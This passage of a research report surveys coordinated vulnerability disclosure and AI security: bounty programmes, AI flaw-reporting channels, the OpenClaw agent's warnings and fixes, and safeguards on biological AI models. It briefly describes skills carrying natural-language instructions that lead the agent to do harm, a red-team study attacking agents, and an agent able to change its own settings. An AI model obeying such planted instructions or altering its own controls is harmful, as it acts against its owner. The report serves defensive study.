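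The share of flaws fixed within 90 days also hardly changed over time. Google (2015) had reported 85% for the first 154 fixed flaws. It also reported 95% for flaws that Project Zero had reported and vendors had fixed since the previous October, but this figure left out many slow fixes, since a flaw reported in December counted only if the vendor had fixed it by mid-February. The deadline may have had most of its effect immediately, which would fit Google's account of slow fixes before the deadline, but Google did not publish comparable figures for that period.

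Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero, found that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix flaws the team reported in 2019 and 52 days to fix those it reported in 2021. The average would still have fallen to about 53 days if the team had divided its 2021 reports among the main vendors as it did in 2019, so a shift from slow vendors such as Microsoft to quick ones such as Linux does not explain the improvement. However, about two-thirds of the improvement came from a mixed group of smaller vendors and projects, whose average fell from 63 days to 29, and Schoen cautions that the team may simply have examined different products in that group.

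Project Zero gives one better comparison, a vendor whose responses to flaws in the same product became 40% faster over seven years. But the vendor might have sped up for other reasons, such as more frequent software updates.

Some of the benefit may also have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other finders reported. Project Zero says it understands that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. If a vendor's engineers fix a flaw that Project Zero reported two weeks sooner by leaving someone else's for two weeks longer, the deadline hasn't reduced the total delay. Project Zero responds that more finders should set deadlines, so that vendors have to rank flaws by seriousness. That would work much less well for volunteers than for vendors that can hire more engineers.

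In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial in which it names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details (Willis, 2025). This tells companies that build on the product that a fix should be coming. The trial was still running in November 2026, when the team's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

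### Estimating the effect of publication

The economists Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tried to isolate the effect of publishing a flaw on how quickly the vendor fixes it. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to see when each flaw became public and when the vendor released a fix. After accounting for features such as the flaw's severity, they estimated that publication made a vendor that had not yet released a fix nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

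Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a fix each day while a flaw is secret. It would fix about 36% of such flaws within 45 days. If publishing a flaw raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the vendor would fix about 68% in the same time.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, took a simpler look at data from this research. It plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 remained unfixed, and the curves did not support the popular belief that publication makes vendors fix flaws faster. The two results can be reconciled if finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. Privately reported flaws would then appear to be fixed faster even if publishing any given flaw sped up its repair. But the statistical model can adjust only for recorded differences, and finders may have published partly because they could tell that a vendor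 would be slow.

The estimate also mainly concerns what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is meant to make vendors act beforehand. A vendor that fears publication will probably start work earlier, but how much earlier is less certain. A coordinating body could test this by randomly assigning vendors deadlines of 45 or 90 days for minor flaws and comparing how quickly they released working fixes.

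### What brings finders in

Coordinated disclosure also depends on finders agreeing to wait. Vendors have offered them credit, money, legal protection and a known place to send reports.

Credit was part of the arrangement from the start. In 2000, Microsoft named the people who found flaws in its security notices only if they had told Microsoft first. In the NTIA survey, 53% of researchers expected at least an acknowledgement, while 14% preferred to remain anonymous. But credit may not be what attracts people to the work. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) asked 159 people who hunt for flaws to rate ten benefits of bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports, and reputation came ninth.

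Money came first, followed by learning, enjoyment and legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the programme's rules. The researchers converted the ratings into a score for each benefit, from which they could estimate how often people would prefer one benefit to another:

P(A preferred to B) = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

Money scored 0.191, safe harbour 0.118 and reputation 0.048. A typical participant would therefore rate money above reputation about 80% of the time (0.191/(0.191 + 0.048)), and safe harbour above reputation about 71% of the time.

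By contrast, only 15% of the researchers in the NTIA survey expected payment, probably because the two studies drew on different groups. Akgul and colleagues recruited mostly through two platforms that run bounty programmes, so their participants had already chosen paid work. The NTIA respondents included people who did security research as part of their jobs and some who had found a flaw by accident. Bounties seem to attract people who want to be paid for looking, but many others will report what they find without payment.

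The same difference affects the evidence on legal fears. In the NTIA survey, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor. Participants in the bounty study ranked legal threats second from last among 16 challenges, but they usually worked under rules that permitted their work, and anyone the law had scared away would not have been in the sample. The fear has some basis. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a survey of security researchers and journalists, 69% of respondents said someone had threatened them or their employer with legal action, though the survey was small and people who had been threatened had more reason to answer it.

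A place to report flaws is of little use if nobody replies. Slow or missing replies were the biggest complaint in the bounty study. In the NTIA survey, 95% of researchers expected a vendor to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, but only 58% had received such notice. More than a quarter had published a flaw because the vendor missed a deadline for responding, and another 20% had considered doing so. This is some of the clearest evidence on why finders stop taking the precaution of coordinating with vendors. Only 18% of those who expected a timeline for the fix thought it should apply regardless of the circumstances. Answering email promptly may therefore keep more finders patient than crediting them publicly, and it costs less than a bounty.

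### Why flaws in AI models fit the process badly

A software flaw usually lies in particular lines of code, which the vendor can correct and test. A model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters set by training. Its developer can train it further or add a filter, which may make the unwanted behaviour rarer, but it is hard to show that the behaviour has gone. If the model is open-weight, these fixes don't change the copies people have already downloaded. A finder who waits 90 days may therefore be no closer to being able to publish safely.

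The same flaw can also affect many companies' models. Shared flaws occur occasionally in conventional computing, as with Spectre and Meltdown, which were design flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Project Zero allowed 216 days for those. It had extended its deadlines in only ten of 2,103 cases, but people who find AI flaws may need to coordinate with several developers much more often.

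It may also be unclear who should receive the report. Suppose a startup's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The startup built it on a model that a hobbyist had fine-tuned from a large company's open-weight model. Any of the three might be responsible, and the finder may not know the hobbyist exists.

Vendors also disagree on what counts as a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting security flaws, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Companies that make models were the most likely to mention them. Many companies that build applications on those models, as startups often do, had generic policies that did not cover AI. The policies also concentrated on technical weaknesses, whereas most recorded AI incidents concerned harmful content, so harmful content may be harder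 to report than a technical flaw.

### Safe harbour for AI research

Outside researchers who test a company's model also risk losing access to it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material lost several accounts and hundreds of dollars in fees. The companies' terms prohibited much of what safety researchers need to test, and existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins.

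The researchers asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who test its systems in good faith, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A technical safe harbour would protect the testers' accounts. Universities or other independent organisations could approve researchers in advance, or a company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

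Malicious users might call themselves researchers, so the proposal protects conduct instead of job titles. People would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, and those who had used a flaw to hurt someone would have no protection. Courts should be able to apply this test reasonably well, but it is harder for an automated system that has to decide within seconds whether to suspend an account. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

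The evidence that these risks deter research comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. As they point out, these discussions left out people who were too worried to do such work, so they can't show how common the problem is. An early draft of the proposal prompted OpenAI to extend its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous.

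### One report for many recipients

In 2025 many of the same researchers proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of more than security problems, and a shared service to pass each report to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version. The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight passed information to other organisations. Many AI researchers the team spoke to did not know these channels existed.

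FLARE-AI is a free, open-source reporting form that asks a few questions about the type of problem and then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are required. Users can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The form also gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess or send even with good intentions. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave such guidance.

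The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some security researchers tried the form on flaws they had already found. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted details such as the model's exact version and whether the finder had reached it through a website or another company's product. The final form requires little information but invites finders to add more. The paper describes a demonstration version and commitments from organisations to receive reports, but not how many people have used the form or whether it led anyone to fix a flaw sooner.

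Sending a report to many recipients also has risks. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen this lead to leaks and slower fixes. If a flaw is in one company's model, telling only that company is probably safer. Wider sharing makes more sense when several models have the same flaw, and even then the finder could send the other developers a summary first.

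Adoption was uneven by late 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had channels for reporting some kinds of flaw, and all three had helped to develop FLARE-AI. But each set its own rules on what people could report, and the 2025 survey of vendors suggests that smaller companies were further behind.

### How often researchers tell developers first

Better channels will achieve little if researchers do not think to use them. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) checked 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, from 2019 to 2024, for any statement that the researchers had contacted a developer before publication. They looked first in the sections most likely to contain such a statement, then searched the whole paper for words such as "disclose" and "contact". They concluded that the field had not widely adopted coordinated disclosure,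 despite conferences' efforts to improve research practices through peer review.

Some researchers may have told a developer without saying so in their papers. Others may have had nobody to tell, for example because they had studied a general weakness in a freely available model or proposed a defence. A fairer measure would count only papers that describe a flaw in a product with an identifiable owner. Lent and colleagues also left out papers that had not been peer reviewed, although researchers post many attack methods without it.

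Part of the explanation is probably that security researchers can gain prestige and bounties from disclosure, whereas language researchers gain most from publishing quickly. A conference could narrow this gap by asking authors whom they told about a flaw and when, as NeurIPS asked about crowdworkers' pay.

### The flawed Linux patches

Security researchers have also had ethical failures. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip a flaw into Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They used false names to send its maintainers a few small changes, some of them deliberately flawed. They said they had warned the maintainers before anyone could add the flawed changes. The university's ethics board had decided that this was not research on human subjects, although the project tested how people responded to deception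 and took up their time.

In April 2021, another member of the group sent the maintainers a new batch of poor changes. In response, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, stopped accepting contributions from the entire university and began to remove earlier ones. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

Linux developers then reviewed 435 past contributions from the university. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair, and most of the others were already fixed or obsolete. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board concluded that maintainers had rejected or ignored all the flawed changes in the original experiment. The episode took up far more of volunteers' time than the experiment itself, and the ban punished many people at the university who had nothing to do with it. Neither the ethics board nor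 the conference's reviewers had stopped the researchers, but the ban put effective pressure on them because they needed the maintainers' cooperation to continue their work on Linux.

Conferences have since tightened their rules. USENIX Security, another leading security conference, made a discussion of ethics compulsory in papers for its 2025 meeting and asks authors to consider everyone the research might affect. Researchers could test whether the rule changes behavior by counting how many teams warned vendors, obtained consent or dropped a risky experiment in papers from before and after it. Such a rule might have prompted Wu and Lu to consider the maintainers' stake in the study, but they would have written the ethics discussion after sending the changes.

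### The burden on maintainers

Even honest flaw reports take time to check. The developers of curl, a free data-transfer program used on billions of devices, opened a bounty programme in 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. But people increasingly used AI to write plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that proved genuine fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025, so the team had to read more than 20 reports on average to find one real flaw, up from fewer than seven. Curl ended the bounty in January 2026.

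AI has also helped people find real flaws in curl, so refusing every report that involved AI would have been a mistake. Removing payments discourages people who send dozens of unchecked reports hoping that one will pay. It may also drive away skilled hunters, for whom money is the main attraction, though the NTIA survey suggests that many other finders don't expect payment. The best test is whether curl receives fewer genuine reports. Another option is to accept reports only from people with good records, but participants in the bounty study already complained that vendors did not take newcomers seriously.

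Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A startup that sells a downloadable AI application in the EU can count as a manufacturer, but a hobbyist who gives software away outside any commercial activity does not. Organisations that support open-source projects used in commercial products have lighter duties and do not face fines, and small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

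While legislators were drafting the Act, security experts objected that a government store of unfixed flaws would attract spies and thieves. Project Zero's experience with leaks gives that concern some weight, though the final duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using. The duty does not require companies to accept reports from outsiders or fix flaws by a certain date. Those obligations are in the main part of the Act, which applies from December 2027. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will then have to tell its maintainer and share any fix it has written. Overstretched volunteers benefit much more from a report with a working fix than from one with a deadline.

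## Public security warnings: flagged models and the OpenClaw agent

Coordinated disclosure usually ends with a public warning that tells people to update a flawed program, replace a flawed model or use it more carefully. The warning protects only those who see it and act. One study counted the software projects that name AI models flagged by a security scanner. The history of OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular in early 2026, shows how its maintainer and users responded to hundreds of warnings.

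### Flagged models in GitHub projects

Some model files can run hidden code on the computer that opens them. The security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face for this and other problems and publishes the results in a database. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 flagged models listed there in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%), spread across 5,040 projects. Developers had also used flagged models in 1,239 web apps on Hugging Face and as the starting point for 419 other models.

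These totals include some harmless uses. The most common name, found in 350 projects, belonged to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated tests. A file may also name a model that the program never loads, and an automatic scanner can flag a safe model. But the search missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name as it runs.

The study can't show whether use fell after the flags, because Nguyen and colleagues looked at GitHub only once. Some developers may have added a model before the scanner flagged it and never returned to its page. The count would also miss developers who removed a model because of the flag. GitHub keeps a dated history of most files, so researchers could check when each project added or dropped a model and compare flagged models with similar unflagged ones.

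The evidence on how developers load these models is stronger. Nguyen and colleagues analysed Python code from 817 of the projects, excluding test files, and found none that checked where a model came from or whether someone had altered it. They found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that exposed the program to the reported flaw. In 272, the loading function had no protective setting. In another 261, it had one, such as an option to accept only a file format that cannot contain code, but the developer had not set it or had switched it off.

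The second figure probably overstates the danger, because PyTorch, a widely used AI library, has applied its protective setting by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Developers who omit the setting are still protected if they run that version or a later one.

### Why worried developers skip early checks

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on other people's models, using 16 interviews, a survey of 86 practitioners and 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents. Their evidence on precautions is what developers said they did, because the researchers did not examine anyone's code.

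Nearly all the developers were concerned about failures. In the survey, 97% rated the risks in fine-tuning data, such as biased or private content, as very or extremely important, and 87% said the same about models leaking private data. But most precautions came late in a project. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 tested their systems for failures, while only five described looking into a model's background and three described examining the data. One recommended checking a model's loading code for anything malicious and choosing a safer file format. Half the interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models and data to have been careful, and one remarked that with Meta, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

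The shortage of early checks is less certain than the concern because the evidence for it comes only from 16 interviewees. The survey did not ask about these checks because it covered only practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned. Most of the 16 were among the 13 people who took part out of 667 Hugging Face users the researchers contacted.

Survey respondents agreed most strongly that a shortage of staff and poor documentation were obstacles, and both averaged 4.26 out of 5. Most (79%) also agreed that unclear policy was a problem. One interviewee was not allowed to use an "untrusted third-party library" but had no clear definition of one. However, respondents agreed with almost every obstacle on the list, so the ratings don't show which one stops people.

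A developer who trusts a supplier's reputation and has little time will probably never look for a security flag, however much they worry about security. News of incidents may do little to change this. People used software irresponsibly or relied on it too heavily in 30.9% of the incidents, yet developers rated this the least important of their concerns. The mismatch is modest, since the concern still scored 4.21 out of 5 and the incidents mostly involved other people's products.

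### OpenClaw's growth and the first warnings

OpenClaw connects an AI model to messaging apps and lets it run commands, edit files and browse the web on its owner's computer. Someone who takes control of the agent may be able to do anything its owner can. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, started it as a weekend project, and its first code dates from 25 November 2025, according to Willison (2026). It changed its name twice before becoming OpenClaw on 29 January 2026.

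By then more than 100,000 people had starred the project on GitHub. A star works like a public bookmark and doesn't mean that someone uses the program. The total was 196,000 by mid-February and about 388,000 by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Warnings didn't stop the growth, though they may have slowed it.

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 security notices about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. There were 73 by 16 February, another 150 by the end of that month, and 247 after that. The number rose partly because more researchers had started looking, so the increase doesn't mean the program was becoming less safe.

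### Which changes followed a warning

Several flaws with clear dates were repaired before the public warning. Techzine reported that OpenClaw's release of 29 January fixed three serious flaws. One of them, which could give an attacker control of the agent, became public on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. A notice of 17 February describes a weakness in how the program checked connecting devices, but GitLab's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* (2026) links it to a fix in version 2026.2.2, released about two weeks earlier, judging by its number. Publication can't have prompted these repairs, but private reports may have, as may the knowledge that the finders would eventually publish.

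OpenClaw's screening of add-ons, which it calls skills, followed a public warning. On 1 February the company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills (12%) on ClawHub, the marketplace where users download them, were malicious, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Six days later (the date is from Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*), the project announced that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal would check every new skill and rescan all active skills daily. ClawHub would put a warning on suspicious skills and block downloads of malicious ones.

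In its announcement, OpenClaw referred to documented attacks on AI agent platforms but did not mention Koi's audit. The timing suggests that the audit influenced the decision to introduce the scans, but the project may already have been planning them. OpenClaw acknowledged that the scans would miss some threats, such as a skill with instructions in ordinary language that lead the agent to do harm.

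Later changes are harder to match to a particular warning. The release notes of 23 February list an automatic updater that is off by default (OpenClaw, 2026). It came two weeks after news reports that many people were running outdated versions, but the entry gives no reason for adding it. In May the project published a notice about a flaw, together with a fix that stops the AI model from changing most of the program's settings (OSV, *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, 2026).

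The number of reports also led to changes in the documentation. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger wrote that the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which it had published 535 and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. To handle reports faster, the maintainers relied on a security policy that defines what the program should and shouldn't protect against. For example, OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, so under the policy it isn't a flaw that other people sharing the agent can use its tools.

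The policy gives users useful information, but it also lets the maintainers decide which warnings are valid. Steinberger applied the same reasoning to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objected that the researchers had switched off protections and then presented the failures as what ordinary users would experience. He may be right about the default settings, but a user who has switched off the same protections would still benefit from the warning.

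Few independent developers could have responded to security warnings as quickly as OpenClaw did. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, which also gave the project AI services and security tools. Nvidia contributed engineers' time, Tencent provided full-time maintainers, and a new non-profit foundation hired staff. Companies that used OpenClaw internally also pressed for better security. Public warnings probably helped attract this support, but a hobbyist without it would have had to ignore most of the same warnings.

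### Whether users installed the fixes

Many users had not installed the January fixes by early February. SecurityScorecard scanned the internet and found 40,214 copies of OpenClaw that outsiders could reach, 63% of them vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Heal Security, using SecurityScorecard's data, reported that 78% of exposed copies were running versions older than the 29 January release. The two percentages are inconsistent, because every older version was vulnerable, but they may come from different stages of a scan whose total was still rising.

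The scan took place within about ten days of the release and covered only copies exposed to the internet. Their owners were probably less careful than most, and some may have tried the program once and forgotten about it. SecurityScorecard also put some of the blame on the software, finding that OpenClaw's default settings left the control panel open to the internet unless the user restricted access (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

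*ASTELD* (2026) cites later counts of about 500,000 reachable copies, with more than 15,000 open to takeover through known flaws. If those counts are comparable with February's, the vulnerable share fell from 63% to about 3%, but they may define a vulnerable copy differently. The share could also have fallen without anyone updating an old copy, because new users would have installed a fixed version. To measure updating, researchers would need to follow the same copies over several weeks and count how many changed version after each warning.

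Some official warnings reached people late. On 9 March, more than five weeks after the January release, WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) still advised administrators in Western Australia's government to replace older versions. WASOC had received no reports of attacks on the government's networks.

### Where the warning appears and who has to act

Developers can easily miss a security flag on Hugging Face because their programs can download a model by name without anyone opening the model's page. For ordinary software, tools such as GitHub's Dependabot alert developers inside their own projects when a component has a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for AI models. They want the shared download tools to warn developers who request a flagged model, or to require their approval before downloading it.

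A warning in the right place should reach more people, but they can still ignore it. Before version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw displayed a warning when a plug-in's security scan failed but still let users install the plug-in. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) classes this as a flaw, because the safe response to a failed scan is to stop the installation. The record doesn't show how many people continued past the warning.

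False alarms give people a reason to continue past a warning. Steinberger wrote that in one month the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. Outsiders can't calculate the error rate without the total number of warnings, but users who often see harmless skills marked as suspicious will probably take the label less seriously.

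Hugging Face could test a better-placed warning by showing it in the download tool to a random half of the developers who request a flagged model, then comparing how many in each half choose another model or a safer file format. It could also measure how much more a default achieves than a warning by adding a third group whose download tool blocks unsafe files unless the developer overrides it.

When ClawHub blocks a malicious skill, it protects everyone who would have downloaded it there, including people who never read security news, but not those who have already installed it. Fixes to OpenClaw itself protect only people who update. The automatic updater is off by default, so most users have to remember to update or find the setting. Turning it on for everyone would close much of that gap, but it would also spread faulty releases, like the two from April that the project discussed in its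 post *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week*. The updater reduces this risk by delaying and staggering stable releases, which leaves time to notice a problem before it reaches every copy.

Stricter defaults also lose maintainers some goodwill. Steinberger wrote that regular users had lost features to changes that mostly guard against threats they will never face. In GitHub's interviews, the maintainers said that tighter limits on the agent's workspace had brought complaints, while looser ones risked security incidents. Members of r/LocalLLaMA similarly disliked precautions that overrode their choices. If maintainers make a safe setting the default but let users change it, they can protect most people who never look at the settings, but some of the most enthusiastic users will remain exposed.

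## Voluntary commitments among scientists who build biological AI models

OpenClaw's maintainers mostly responded to flaws that other people had found. Some scientists who build biological AI models have instead tried to agree on precautions in advance, mainly through promises that nobody enforces.

Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as DNA sequences or the shapes of proteins, instead of ordinary text. A researcher might use one to predict whether a mutation causes disease or to design a protein that blocks a virus. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains the worry that a model that helps with medicines can also help someone do harm.

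In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the research group Epoch AI collected 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found that universities had produced the vast majority of those described publicly. Universities can afford to build them because most are small by current standards, much of the data comes from public databases, and about one in five is a fine-tuned version of an existing model. Companies may have many more that they never publish.

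### The drug designers who looked for poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for medicines. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a conference talk on how people could misuse such AI. To prepare, the researchers used their software to search for toxic molecules. It proposed 40,000 in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons, but the researchers did not make any of them.

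In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published an account of how a company came to consider the misuse of its software. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote, and they called themselves naive. The company had worked on Ebola and on substances that damage nerves, but its staff worked on computers and had always tried to avoid toxicity, so they assumed that security concerns applied to other people. They examined their own software after receiving an invitation, and the result was hard to dismiss. This fits Gates's finding that AI researchers respond better to specific projects close to their skills than to general arguments, though it is one company's account of its own change of mind.

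The four researchers withheld details of their method and had Spiez approve the paper before they submitted it. The editor and reviewers then cut more, according to Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The paper's recommendations included offering models through a controlled online service, setting up a hotline for reporting dangerous work, and training computing students in ethics (King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

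Ekins reports that the paper led to talks to government agencies and arms-control bodies, a call from the FBI, and coverage in a dozen or more news outlets. None of this shows that another company changed its software. Ekins has since asked whether the paper should have been published, and wants researchers to weigh benefits and risks before they start such work. A demonstration may persuade colleagues better than an argument, but it can also suggest harmful uses to other people.

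### The protein-design commitments

In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. Computational biologists, ethicists, science publishers and White House staff attended, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. Discussions at the summit and afterwards led to a statement in March 2024, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*.

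Signatories make ten promises. They will avoid research likely to cause overall harm, help respond to disease outbreaks, and buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They will evaluate their software, reduce any meaningful risks, and report worrying research practices. They also promise to improve DNA screening and methods of evaluation, discuss risks at regular secure meetings, tell the public about benefits and risks, and revise the commitments when necessary.

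The organisers invited senior researchers to sign the statement, and 154 had signed about a week after the launch, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). By April 2025 there were 186 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker. More than four-fifths of the signatures came in the first week or so, which suggests that the statement mostly attracted people who already agreed with it. GeekWire noted that nobody from Google DeepMind was among the early signers, and the company pointed to its own AI principles. Two of its scientists had signed by 2025.

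The statement lets signatories carry out the promises "in ways that are appropriate for them". It suggests methods but requires none, and signatories decide for themselves which risks are meaningful. One signatory might hire outside experts to test a model for a month, another might discuss the risks at a lab meeting, and both could say they had evaluated their software. The statement has no deadlines, progress reports or penalties. Signing it does not commit a scientist's university, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*.

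One early commentary, *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, said the commitments contained many principles but relatively few concrete actions. It also suggested that they might prevent burdensome regulation, which would give scientists a selfish reason to sign. Still, the promise to meet and review risks had some visible result, as a workshop in January 2025 built on the commitments and produced recommendations for scientists, policymakers and funders (*Responsible Biodesign Workshop*).

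### Buying DNA from suppliers that screen

The commitment about DNA is the most concrete of the ten. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and scientists usually start by ordering DNA that encodes it. Suppliers that screen orders check that the customer is legitimate and compare the requested sequence with known hazards. An industry group introduced such checks in 2009, and the US government published recommendations in 2010, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025).

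An auditor could check the promise to buy DNA from suppliers that screen by comparing a lab's invoices with a list of those suppliers. To check the promise about evaluation, the auditor would have to decide which tests a model needed, whether the developers had run them properly, and whether the remaining risk was small enough to justify a release. Buying screened DNA is also easy, because the supplier does the screening. The NeurIPS question about crowdworkers' pay had similar advantages. But the commitments do not provide for any audit, so in practice signatories are trusted to keep both promises.

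Even if every signatory kept the promise, it might change little. Signatories who already buy from suppliers that screen orders don't have to do anything new, and the people most likely to misuse DNA won't sign. The promise could still help if suppliers that don't screen lost enough customers to make them start. But orders that one supplier refuses can go to another, and IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers need to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. It concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not achieved this.

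The commitments suggest sharing a list of suppliers that screen, which would help honest buyers. But IFP argues that incomplete screening deters criminals only as long as they can't tell which suppliers screen, and a public list would make it easier for them to find out. Legally requiring every supplier to screen would remove this conflict.

### How many models have safeguards

Signing a statement is easier than changing a model, and few biological AI models have any documented safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found them in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. The study is probably Epoch AI's 2025 count, which Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* as fewer than 3% of "over 360" models. By either figure, only about ten models had documented safeguards.

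In Epoch AI's newer collection, about 38 of the 1,196 models (3.2%) have a safeguard. More than half of those are general language models from frontier labs, which Epoch included because they can answer questions about biology. Of the roughly 1,170 remaining models, about 17 (1.4%) have a safeguard and about 12 report a risk assessment before release.

The two counts used different methods, so the fall from 3% to 1.4% doesn't show that scientists became less careful. The 2025 count concentrated on leading models, which more often have safeguards, while the newer one also included obscure models found through a wide search. The 2025 count also treated risk evaluations as safeguards, and the newer one counted them separately.

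Both counts may make the field look more careless than it is. Epoch used AI to extract most of the newer data from papers, and people checked every safeguard the AI reported but not every model for which it reported none. The counts would also miss safeguards that developers never wrote about. More importantly, many biological models pose little danger and don't need a safeguard. But even if only one in twenty of the 1,170 models needed one, that would be about 59 models, more than three times the number that have one.

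Another study cited in the *International AI Safety Report* rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of the tools with that rating, 61.5% were fully open source. The rating took accessibility into account, so open tools were more likely to get a high rating. The rating is still a better guide to where safeguards matter than a count of every model.

Neither of Epoch's counts compares signatories of the 2024 commitments with other developers, so they can't show whether signing made a difference. Researchers could find out with fairly little effort, because the signatories' names are public and Epoch shares its safeguard data on request. A simple comparison of the two groups would be biased, since careful scientists were probably more likely to sign. A better study would compare how each lab's precautions changed after its leader signed with changes at similar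 labs whose leaders did not.

### The virus data left out of Evo

Evo is one of the few biological models with a well-documented precaution. It learns patterns in DNA and can write new sequences, much as a language model writes text. Researchers at the non-profit Arc Institute, Stanford and Berkeley trained the first version on 2.7 million genomes from bacteria, similar single-celled organisms, and the viruses that infect them. In *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*, Nguyen, Poli and colleagues report that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, "for safety considerations".

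Evo 2, released in February 2025, was trained on DNA from all the main branches of life, including human DNA. The team again excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants) to make it less likely that anyone could use the model to design a harmful virus. The risk is plausible because the team has used its models to design working viruses, though these infect only bacteria. EleutherAI filtered the training data of its language models for a similar reason.

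The developers found that the filtering made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them, so it is less useful to people who study those viruses to treat or prevent disease. This is also evidence that the filtering worked. When the team deliberately tried to get dangerous output, Evo 2 produced "effectively random" sequences for proteins from harmful viruses, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. The developers ran these tests themselves on the model as released, and later training can restore abilities removed in this way.

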